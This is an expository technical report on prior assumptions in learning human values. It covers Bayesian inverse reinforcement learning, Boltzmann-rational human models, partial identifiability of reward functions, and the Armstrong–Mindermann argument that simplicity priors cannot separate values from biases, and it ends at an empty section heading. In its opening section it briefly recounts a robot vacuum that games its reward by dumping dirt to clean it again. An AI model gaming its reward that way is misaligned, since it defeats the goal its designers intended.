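# Prior assumptions in learning human values: explicit priors and the alternatives to them

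## What value learning is and where assumptions enter

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person values from data about that person, such as choices, demonstrations, corrections or ratings, in order to act on the result. The usual motive is that writing a goal down by hand tends to go wrong. Soares writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will do what its program specifies, which may fit its makers' intentions poorly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a smaller example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

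Learning the goal from people avoids that mistake but requires assumptions of its own. The same behaviour usually fits many accounts of what the person values, so the learner needs something besides the behaviour to favour one of them.

### The basic terms

A reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is. A policy determines what an agent does in each state. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt, the action is the response, and the policy gives each possible response a probability.

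Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that maximises reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Copying the behaviour directly would be simpler, but as *What is ambitious value learning?* points out, imitation can at best match the person. A machine that inferred the person's goals could do better than the person, but it would also have to identify which of the person's actions were mistakes.

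Chatbot developers mostly work from comparisons. They show people two responses to one prompt and ask which is better. A reward model is a network trained on these answers to score a system's outputs, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards high scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

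1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions inside this formula: only differences in reward matter, and preferences are transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z will tend to prefer x to z). Both fail in practice, according to the same work. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

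An assistance game is a formal game in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the person wants coffee, the machine's goal is for the person to get coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The machine is scored on the person's actual reward, whereas a chatbot trained with a reward model is scored on predicted approval. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in Minecraft, where an assistant that hasn't seen the plan helps a person build a house. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks a single block, and the assistant removes the rest of the excess. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant has to start with some assumptions about which ones people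 are likely to want.

### Dewey's pool of utility functions

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gives an early general statement of the idea. Dewey objected that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which does not match human goals. He proposed instead giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions (what this report calls reward functions, applied to a whole history), each with a probability that depends on what the agent has seen and done so far. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) likewise models a value learner as a probability distribution over values that changes as information comes in.

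The agent chooses an action in three steps. It considers every future history h that could follow the action a. It scores each history by every utility function U in the pool, weighting each function by the probability that it would have if that history came about. Then it averages over the histories according to how likely the action makes them:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h).

The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that has a sandwich to deliver and can fly to the customer's workplace or home. The numbers here are invented. The pool holds two utility functions. One gives 1 for delivery at work and 0 for delivery at home, and has probability 0.7. The other gives the reverse and has probability 0.3. Flying to the workplace then has value 0.7 and flying home 0.3. The drone can also text the customer first, which reduces utility by 0.1. In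 every future that contains a truthful reply, one of the two functions has probability 1 and the drone flies to the right place, so texting has value 0.9. The drone texts first without being programmed to ask, because the formula uses the probabilities that would hold at the end of each history, after the reply.

Dewey added that the designers must supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function", which the formula represents as P(U | h). This term has to contain both the starting probabilities and a rule for what an observation implies about values, and most of the difficulty of value learning comes from it.

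### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A way to fill in the term already existed for small problems. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a person's actions as evidence about the person's reward function and apply Bayes' theorem. A prior is the set of probabilities that hypotheses have before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the set of probabilities after the data. For a reward function R and data D,

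P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R),

which reads: the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior.

The data are pairs of a state and the action that the person took there. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that the person's policy stays the same throughout. The second assumption lets them treat each pair as independent evidence once R is fixed, so the likelihoods of the single pairs multiply. For one pair they need a measure of how good the action was. Write Q(s, a; R) for the total reward that the person can expect, under R, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after, with later rewards discounted. The likelihood of the action is then

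P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in that state. This is Boltzmann rationality: people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, spell out what the constant β does. Near zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks only the best options. With two options and β = 1 the formula turns into the Bradley–Terry model, so reward models for chatbots rest on the same picture of how people choose.

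Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect this scheme to three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for beneficial AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The prior formally represents the machine's initial uncertainty.

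The Bayesian approach has been slow to scale. Bajgar and colleagues note that the inverse reinforcement learning used in real products, such as route planning in Google Maps and self-driving cars, generally produces a single estimate of the reward function instead of a posterior. Earlier Bayesian methods were mostly limited to finite problems or problems with few dimensions. Their method learns from the raw pixels of two Atari games, which they say no Bayesian method had done before, but this is still far from inferring a posterior over everything a person cares about.

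### Three places for assumptions

Assumptions enter this calculation through the hypothesis space, through the weights on it, and through the human model.

The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that the learner can consider. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a typical one, in which the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer. If a person cares about something that is not among those features, the corresponding reward function has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. Both this problem and a wrong human model are called misspecification.

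The prior in the strict sense is the distribution over the weights. In the same 2026 model, each feature's weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and a Dirichlet process allows different demonstrators to have different values or to share them. This prior is explicit because someone has written it down, so others can read, dispute and change it before learning starts. An implicit prior, or inductive bias, is a learning method's unstated tendency to prefer some hypotheses among those that fit the data equally well; neural networks have one. Some cases fall in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast Ramachandran and Amir, who put an explicit prior on rewards, with Ziebart and colleagues (2008), who put a uniform prior on trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions) and so put a prior on rewards indirectly.

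A simplicity prior, which is meant to work for any subject, gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. In the common form of the prior, each additional bit halves the probability.

The human model is the assumed link between what a person values and what the person does or says, and it supplies the likelihood. A human model written as a function from reward functions to policies is called a planner. Boltzmann rationality, one of many human models, contains a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. It treats deviations from the best option as random mistakes that are more frequent when little is at stake. Under this model, a person who gambles away the rent every Friday probably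 values gambling.

The three are not fully separate. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't show whether a person wants something more strongly or chooses more carefully.

### Cake and salad

A small example illustrates all three. Suppose a person chooses between cake and salad ten times and takes cake nine times. The hypothesis space contains hypothesis A, which gives cake a value of 1 and salad a value of 0, and hypothesis B, which gives them equal value. The human model is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.

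Under A, the probability of choosing cake each time is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.731, and the probability of choosing salad is 0.269. Under B, each is 0.5. The likelihood of the observed sequence is 0.731⁹ × 0.269 ≈ 0.0160 under A and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under B, so the data favour A by about 16.4 to 1.

The final probability of A also depends on the prior. If A and B start with even odds, A ends with a probability of 16.4 / 17.4, or about 0.94. If the prior on A is only 0.01, the odds after the data are 16.4 to 99, and A ends at about 0.14. A simplicity prior would give A this lower starting probability if A took between six and seven bits more to describe than B. So after seeing the same ten meals and applying the same rule, a learner with the first prior is fairly sure that the person likes cake, while a learner with the second thinks that the person probably does not care.

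More meals would settle this quarrel. If the nine-in-ten pattern continues, the sceptical learner reaches about 0.73 after twenty choices and 0.98 after thirty:

| Choices observed | Likelihood ratio, A to B | A, from a prior of 0.5 | A, from a prior of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 270 | 0.996 | 0.73 |
| 30 | about 4,430 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |

The other two assumptions also affect the result. The first ten choices favour A by about 39 to 1 if β = 2, but by only 5.4 to 1 if β = 0.5. A reward function that values cake at 2.2 predicts cake nine times in ten and fits the ten choices about 2.4 times as well as A does. Because it was never in the hypothesis space, its probability will stay at zero after any number of meals.

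A machine that has to act early cannot wait for the amount of evidence in the table's last row. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a block-building task in which a robot considers two target shapes. At one point the person's shape allows only one good move, a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. The person places a block at the side. Even if the robot assumes that people always choose optimally, this move is only twice as likely under the true goal as under the other. If the robot gave the true goal a prior of 0.25, its belief in that goal rises only to 0.4, and it finishes the wrong shape. Whenever the prior on the true goal is below one third, the person has no move that would prevent this. Their remedy keeps the prior but changes the human model, so that the robot assumes people choose moves partly to inform it. The robot can then tell the two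 shapes apart when the person places a block at the side.

### What a stated prior does

An explicit prior has four functions in value learning, and any alternative has to perform them in another way or do without them.

1. It ranks hypotheses that the data cannot separate. When two goals make an action equally likely, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark, the robot learns nothing from it that would distinguish them, and its relative confidence in the two stays where the prior put it. For some pairs of hypotheses this remains true however much data arrives.

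2. It leaves uncertainty that an agent can act on. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and does not know which the person wants. Suppose that its posterior is 0.52 for a person who values only paperclips and 0.48 for one who values only staples. A robot that keeps just the likelier hypothesis makes 90 paperclips, for an expected value of 46.8. A robot that keeps both makes 50 of each and gets 50 for certain. The posterior also shows where a question would help most, and Bajgar and colleagues use theirs to choose which demonstration to request next.

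3. People can read it and dispute it before training. "One per cent for liking cake" is a claim that someone can call silly on the spot. How well this works depends on the form of the prior. Laidlaw and colleagues draw the goals for their Minecraft game from a dataset of houses, and a critic can browse such a dataset but will hardly find a line in it to object to. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, name the choice of representation first among the difficulties of putting prior knowledge into such systems.

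4. It updates by a known rule. Given the human model, Bayes' theorem fixes what each observation does to each hypothesis, so anyone can recompute the step from 0.01 to 0.14 and see whether the prior or the data produced the answer. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add that a prior keeps a few data points from dragging the estimate far off. In larger problems nobody can do the sum exactly. Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior and Bajgar and colleagues approximate it, so the rule stays known while the result is only as good as the approximation.

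## Why more data cannot replace the prior

A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, because it enters the calculation only once, while every new batch of observations multiplies the odds. In the cake example, every ten choices favoured hypothesis A (cake is worth 1 and salad 0) over hypothesis B (both are worth the same) by 16.4 to 1. Even a learner that starts with odds of a million to one against A will favour A after fifty choices, because 16.4⁵ is about 1.2 million.

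Data can change the odds between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses give the data different probabilities. If they agree on the probability of every possible observation, the ratio between them in the posterior always equals their ratio in the prior, however much data is collected. A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would leave a set of such hypotheses instead of a single one.

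### A person who picks the worse option

We can add a hypothesis C to the cake example, under which the person values salad at 1 and cake at 0 but systematically picks the worse option. In the Boltzmann formula, this means replacing β = 1 with β = −1. The probability of taking cake is then e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.731, the same as under A. A weaker version of C is familiar, since people who would rather eat healthily often give in and order dessert.

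Because A and C agree about every meal, a learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 for A over C keeps those odds however many meals it observes. The probability of C can still change. Suppose the learner starts with 0.495 on A, 0.5 on B and 0.005 on C. After thirty choices in the nine-in-ten pattern, B has almost nothing left, A has 0.99 and C has 0.01. No observation favoured a salad lover over a cake lover, but the probability of C has doubled because A and C have divided B's share in their original ratio.

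That ratio can decide what a machine does. If the prior favours C by 60 to 40, a machine that picks the person's meals would serve salad indefinitely to someone who chooses cake nine times in ten.

### The general statistical result

Econometricians meet the same problem when several economic models imply the same observable statistics. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) showed that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model if the prior is proper (its probabilities add up to one) and covers all the parameters. But Poirier writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior distribution is identical to the prior. Using an improper prior, such as one that spreads equal weight over an infinite range, is not a safe way to avoid the issue, because the posterior may then not be a probability distribution.

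It helps to split each hypothesis into what the data can reveal and what they cannot. Write φ for the probability that the person takes cake, and h for the full account of the person's values and way of choosing. Then

P(φ, h | D) = P(φ | D) × P(h | φ).

The data D change the first factor, making it nearly certain whether φ is 0.731 or 0.5. The second factor, which divides the 0.731 between A and C, comes entirely from the prior. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derived a large-sample approximation of the posterior for models with this structure and used it to analyse how Bayesian and frequentist answers differ. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) also finds that, in the limit, the data locate a region of possible answers and the prior fixes the probabilities inside it.

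The prior still affects decisions based on the posterior, even with unlimited data. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that a decision rule that averages over the region depends on an "unrevisable conditional prior even asymptotically". One response is to consider a set of priors and choose the action whose worst case is least bad. This gives little guidance in the cake example, because the worst case for serving cake (C is true) and the worst case for serving salad (A is true) have the same loss.

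### Four ambiguities in a reward function

C assumes a very strange chooser, but even if the learner knows exactly how people choose, behaviour leaves several features of a reward function open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies these features for each common kind of data. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. The paper also treats an application as a function, which takes a reward function and returns an output, such as the best policy. An ambiguity is harmless for an application if all the reward functions that the data leave open give the same output.

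Scale is the simplest ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so scale is harmless for a machine that serves one person with one learned reward function. It matters when a machine averages over several reward functions, as in Dewey's formula. In the earlier paperclip example, a robot with probabilities of 0.52 for paperclips and 0.48 for staples did best by making 50 of each. Doubling all the numbers in the staples function doesn't change what a staple lover would choose, but it makes the robot switch to making only staples, because 90 staples now scores 86.4 and 50 of each scores 74.

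Potential shaping moves reward around in time without changing what is worth doing. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R₁ for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number below one by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Suppose that a commuter with γ = 0.9 gets a reward of 10 on arriving home and can walk there in two steps, through a park or along a street. Set Φ to 5 in the park and to 0 everywhere else. Under R₂, stepping into the park earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step from the park to home earns 10 − 5 = 5. The route through the park is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, exactly what it was worth before (0.9 × 10) and exactly what the street is worth. On paper R₂ describes someone who enjoys the park and R₁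 someone who only wants to get home, yet the two people walk the same way. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so a machine that uses the same discount factor can ignore it.

Another ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a ferry is equally likely to land at the north pier or the south pier. A passenger who values each landing at 1 boards as readily as one who values north at 2 and south at 0, or north at 100 and south at −98, because the average is 1 in every case. The difference has no effect on the best policy as long as the probabilities stay the same.

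Finally, behaviour gives little information about states that nobody visits. If the commuter chooses perfectly and never enters a museum, the rewards inside it can take almost any value, as long as the penalty for entering is large enough to keep the commuter out. A person who makes occasional Boltzmann mistakes is more informative because they eventually try every action. Rewards then remain completely unconstrained only in states that no sequence of actions could reach.

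The table below gives Skalse and colleagues' results for the main kinds of data. "Noisy" means that people make Boltzmann errors with a known β, and a step is one move from one state to the next.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect chooser who uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The policy of a noisy chooser | Potential shaping; the division of reward among an action's possible outcomes |
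| Recorded behaviour of a noisy chooser | The same, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting states; the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | The same, and scale |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the frequency of a person's errors shows how much better one history is than another, while error-free choices show only which is better. This advantage depends on the errors following the Boltzmann formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

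### When the environment changes

Most of these ambiguities are harmless for finding the best policy in the environment where the learning took place. Noiseless comparisons are the main exception, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show which gambles are worth taking.

Reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can disagree in a new environment. If the ferry company changes its timetable so that every ferry lands at the south pier, boarding is worth 1 to the first passenger, 0 to the second and −98 to the third, even though all three reward functions fitted the old behaviour perfectly. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem covers all data that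 can be computed from the long-run values of actions, including the choices of both perfect and noisy choosers. They add that if the two environments share few reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which acts as an implicit prior.

The theorem assumes that reward can depend on where an action leads. A designer can remove the ambiguity about outcomes by letting reward depend only on the current state and the action, but this is itself an assumption that narrows the hypothesis space. Collecting different data also helps, more than collecting additional data of the same kind. Watching passengers under several timetables would distinguish the three reward functions, as would asking people to compare landing at one pier with landing at the other.

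All of this assumes that the human model is known. In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) remarks that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. He concludes that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Hypothesis C belongs to the harder problem in which the learner must also infer the human model.

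### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the most general form of that problem. They describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R). The planner p contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and bias, and it turns the reward function R into the person's policy π, so that p(R) = π. The learner has to infer the pair from π.

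They then give the learner the environment and the person's complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. Observing more behaviour would therefore add no information. A pair is compatible if it produces this policy, and they ask what the compatible pairs have in common.

Even perfect knowledge of behaviour rules out no reward function unless the learner also assumes something about planners. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. The proof uses the planner p that returns π for every input, so p(R) = π whatever R is.

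The same gap appears in the Bayesian calculation. To find the likelihood of a policy given a reward function, the learner has to add up the contributions of all planners, each weighted by its prior probability:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

This sum cannot be computed without the prior P(p), so even a method that uses only the likelihood relies on a prior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies, by itself, what ought to be.

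They also distinguish the problem from ambiguities that earlier work had found. The ambiguity about scale is harmless, and watching a perfectly rational person act in a wide enough range of environments resolves other ambiguities. But no range of environments separates A from C, because a person who reliably picks the worse option will do so in all of them.

### The half-maximal regret bound

How badly can a machine do if it knows nothing about the reward function? The usual measure is regret, the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy:

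Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under R, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be arbitrarily corrupt. For every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

Whatever the machine does, then, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

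To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap G between its best and worst policies, and its negative, −R. A policy π loses under −R whatever it gains under R, so its regrets under the two always add up to G, and at least one of them must be G/2 or more.

In the cake example, G is 1. Always serving cake has a regret of 0 under A and 1 under C. Tossing a coin has a regret of 0.5 under both, and no policy guarantees a lower regret. The bound applies to the worst case, so it does not mean that machines that learn values will usually fail. If a machine's odds are 99 to 1 for A, serving cake has an expected regret of only 0.01. But those odds came from the prior, and without them there is no basis for choosing cake over the coin.

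### What a simplicity prior leaves open

Results of this kind are common in learning theory, where they are called "no free lunch" theorems. The standard way around them is a simplicity prior, which removes many absurd hypotheses in other fields. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not remove the hypothesis that a person always picks the worse option.

The argument starts from three degenerate pairs, each of which reproduces the person's whole policy. The example is again the person who gambles away the rent every Friday.

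- The rote pair combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the gambler values nothing and goes to the casino out of pure habit, so a machine could let anything happen without harming the gambler's interests.
- The greedy pair combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. The gambler is perfectly rational and wants exactly this life, debts included.
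- The anti-greedy pair reverses both signs. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does. Every action of the gambler's life is then a mistake.

These pairs are simple because the shortest program that produces any compatible pair needs only two more instructions to produce a degenerate one. The first applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and the second wraps the policy in one of the three degenerate forms. Both instructions are short, since the greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares actions. If the two together take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, so no realistic account of the gambler can be shorter than the degenerate ones by more than c bits.

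The two sign changes cause a further problem. For any compatible pair (p, R), there is a planner −p that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Applied to −R, it returns the original policy, so (−p, −R) is also compatible and differs in length by at most c bits. Hypothesis C is this construction applied to A, apart from an added constant that affects no choice. Because the construction also applies to the correct pair, what a person wants and its exact opposite have similar description lengths under a simplicity prior.

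Two pairs of "similar" length can still differ by several bits. Under a prior that halves with every additional bit, a seven-bit difference means odds of 128 to 1, which would reassure most people if they favoured the right pair. But the theorem doesn't establish which pair is shorter, and the difference depends on the programming language used to measure length.

### What is proved and what is argued

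The claims so far are theorems, given the definitions. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is considerably longer than the shortest compatible pair. If they are right, a simplicity prior favours degenerate accounts over reasonable ones; otherwise, the reasonable pair might still rank first under that prior.

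The main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of detail about human error. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, a reasonable pair makes it possible to calculate how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because nothing is a mistake under the rote and greedy pairs and everything is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

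They add that human judgements about rationality vary in ways that behaviour does not determine. In one comparison, American and Indian participants explained the same actions differently. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky gave people a classic puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one reasonable pair means settling many such disputes, and settling each one adds information. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple route from behaviour to values without finding one.

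*Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere other than behaviour.

### Could Occam's razor suffice after all?

One possible weakness is that description length is defined only relative to a programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages. A designer could invent one in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and everything else takes millions of characters. They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the sign changes and wrappings are short, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The objection is correct but does little to help the learner, because the designer would already have to know the reasonable pair to invent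 such a language. Choosing that language would amount to writing an explicit prior.

A more serious reply is that the theorems are all correct but the conjecture is false. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour may well use the person's real values and habits of thought, since these produced the behaviour. In that case the degenerate pairs contain the reasonable pair, because they need it to compute the policy, and the extra code makes them slightly longer. A search for the shortest program would then find the reasonable pair first. On this view, the evidence about anchoring shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the same behaviour. The claim about information does not show that it is more complex either, because a program can carry information that its output lacks and still be the shortest program for that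 output.

The reply also objects that the original argument would count equally against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can construct degenerate pairs there too, such as no initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists have also searched for the right laws for centuries without finishing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

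The comparison with physics is weaker than it seems, because someone who wants only to predict events can use the degenerate laws without harm, since they predict the same events. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction for people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it, whereas a value learner looks for preferences in order to satisfy them. All compatible pairs predict a person's behaviour equally well, so success at prediction cannot show which pair to act on. Physicists do face a similar difficulty when they ask what would have happened under other conditions, because the answer depends on what counts as a law and what counts as a condition. But they can often create those conditions and observe the result, whereas no experiment on behaviour alone would show that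 what the gambler does on Fridays is a mistake.

The conjecture remains open. It is false only if a short calculation can recover a person's biases from their behaviour, and nobody has found one. That is some evidence for Armstrong and Mindermann, but failing to find a short program is always weak evidence that none exists. The simplest mechanism behind human behaviour might also not divide into a planner and a reward function. It could consist of many interacting parts, and someone would then have to judge which parts a machine should serve and which it should help people overcome.

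Even if the reply succeeds and the reasonable pair comes first, its negative and the rote and greedy pairs would follow within c bits. A learner that kept the full posterior would still give these alternatives some probability, and the choice of language would set the proportions.

Some obvious repairs also fail. Counting a program's running time along with its length does not exclude the rote pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to the other two pairs under a slightly different definition of a planner. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one half of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that combined the rote pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.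 A designer could also exclude each bad pair by hand, but the list of exclusions would grow until it contained most of the information in a reasonable pair.

### What speech and other evidence change

It seems perverse to ignore what people say about their own values, such as "I should be exercising instead of watching television". But speech is formally one more kind of behaviour, so it cannot rule out the degenerate pairs. The policy in the theorems covers everything the person would do or say in any situation, and each degenerate pair reproduces all of it. The greedy pair describes someone who wants to watch television and also wants to say that sentence.

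Speech can change the odds between A and C, which behaviour could never do, once the learner assumes a connection between words and values. Suppose the cake eater says "I like salad better", and the learner assumes people report their preferences correctly nine times in ten. The statement is nine times as probable under C as under A, so the odds for A over C fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1. Two more such statements, if each counted as independent evidence, would bring the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of C.

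The sentences changed the odds only because the learner brought the nine-in-ten assumption to them. A learner that expects people to praise salad whatever they prefer, because salad sounds virtuous, would stay at 99 to 1. Now add a hypothesis D, under which the person likes cake but claims to like salad to make a good impression. If D predicts the same meals and sentences as C, the odds between C and D stay where the prior put them. Asking the person "Do you mean that?" doesn't help, because the answer is another sentence that both hypotheses can predict.

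Observing how a person reaches a decision, as well as what they do, still requires assumptions to interpret the data. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, either because she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read her decision procedure would know which motive she had, provided that the quantity labelled "probability of winning" really represents that. An investigator could perhaps trust such labels in a computer program, but a brain has none, so the investigator would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents before drawing conclusions about what Alice wants.

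People nevertheless make such judgements routinely and often agree. Most observers would say that the gambler has a problem rather than an unusual preference for being poor. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share assumptions about values and mistakes that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These are the normative assumptions that a value learner lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them would let a machine infer the rest from data, though they leave open how small the set could be.

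## Writing down a prior over reward functions

Observers who agree that the gambler has a problem rely on assumptions they did not get from the gambler's behaviour. A designer can try to give a machine such assumptions by writing down a probability distribution over reward functions. Researchers have proposed many such priors since 2007, mostly for mazes and simple robots. They seem to have based their choices on mathematical convenience at least as often as on any view about people.

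### A separate reward for each state

The simplest prior draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, so learning the reward of one state gives no information about the reward of another. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the least informative distribution that fits what one already knows. They then list several possible distributions for a single state's reward.

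"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" offers a uniform prior for designers who are "completely agnostic", making every reward between −Rmax and Rmax equally likely. A designer who doesn't want to name a maximum can try an improper prior that gives equal weight to all real numbers.

For the many real tasks in which most states hardly matter, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a prior on each state's reward r that is either Gaussian (a bell curve), with density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), or Laplacian, with density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). Both peak at zero, but they treat strong preferences differently. In a building with ten rooms, one person might value a single room at 4 and the rest at 0, while another values four rooms at 1 each and the rest at 0. The Laplacian gives both people the same density, because the absolute values add up to 4 in each case. A Gaussian with σ = 1 gives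 the second person about 400 times the density of the first, because it depends on the sum of the squares, which is 16 for the first person and 4 for the second. So a designer who picks the Gaussian has assumed that people rarely care about one thing far more than about everything else.

For planning tasks, where only a few states are goals, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. Under this prior, a reward at 1 per cent of the maximum has about five times the density of a reward at half the maximum.

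Methods without a stated prior often assume one implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's original inverse reinforcement learning algorithm (2000) returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, as long as the expert acts optimally and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. According to *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most other non-Bayesian algorithms also amount to a search for the most probable reward function, with different priors and measures of fit.

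Researchers who state a prior often choose a uniform one. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) both mention that a prior can encode knowledge about the task, but use a uniform prior. This choice is computationally attractive because Ramachandran and Amir proved that their sampling method converges quickly when the prior is uniform.

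### Links between states

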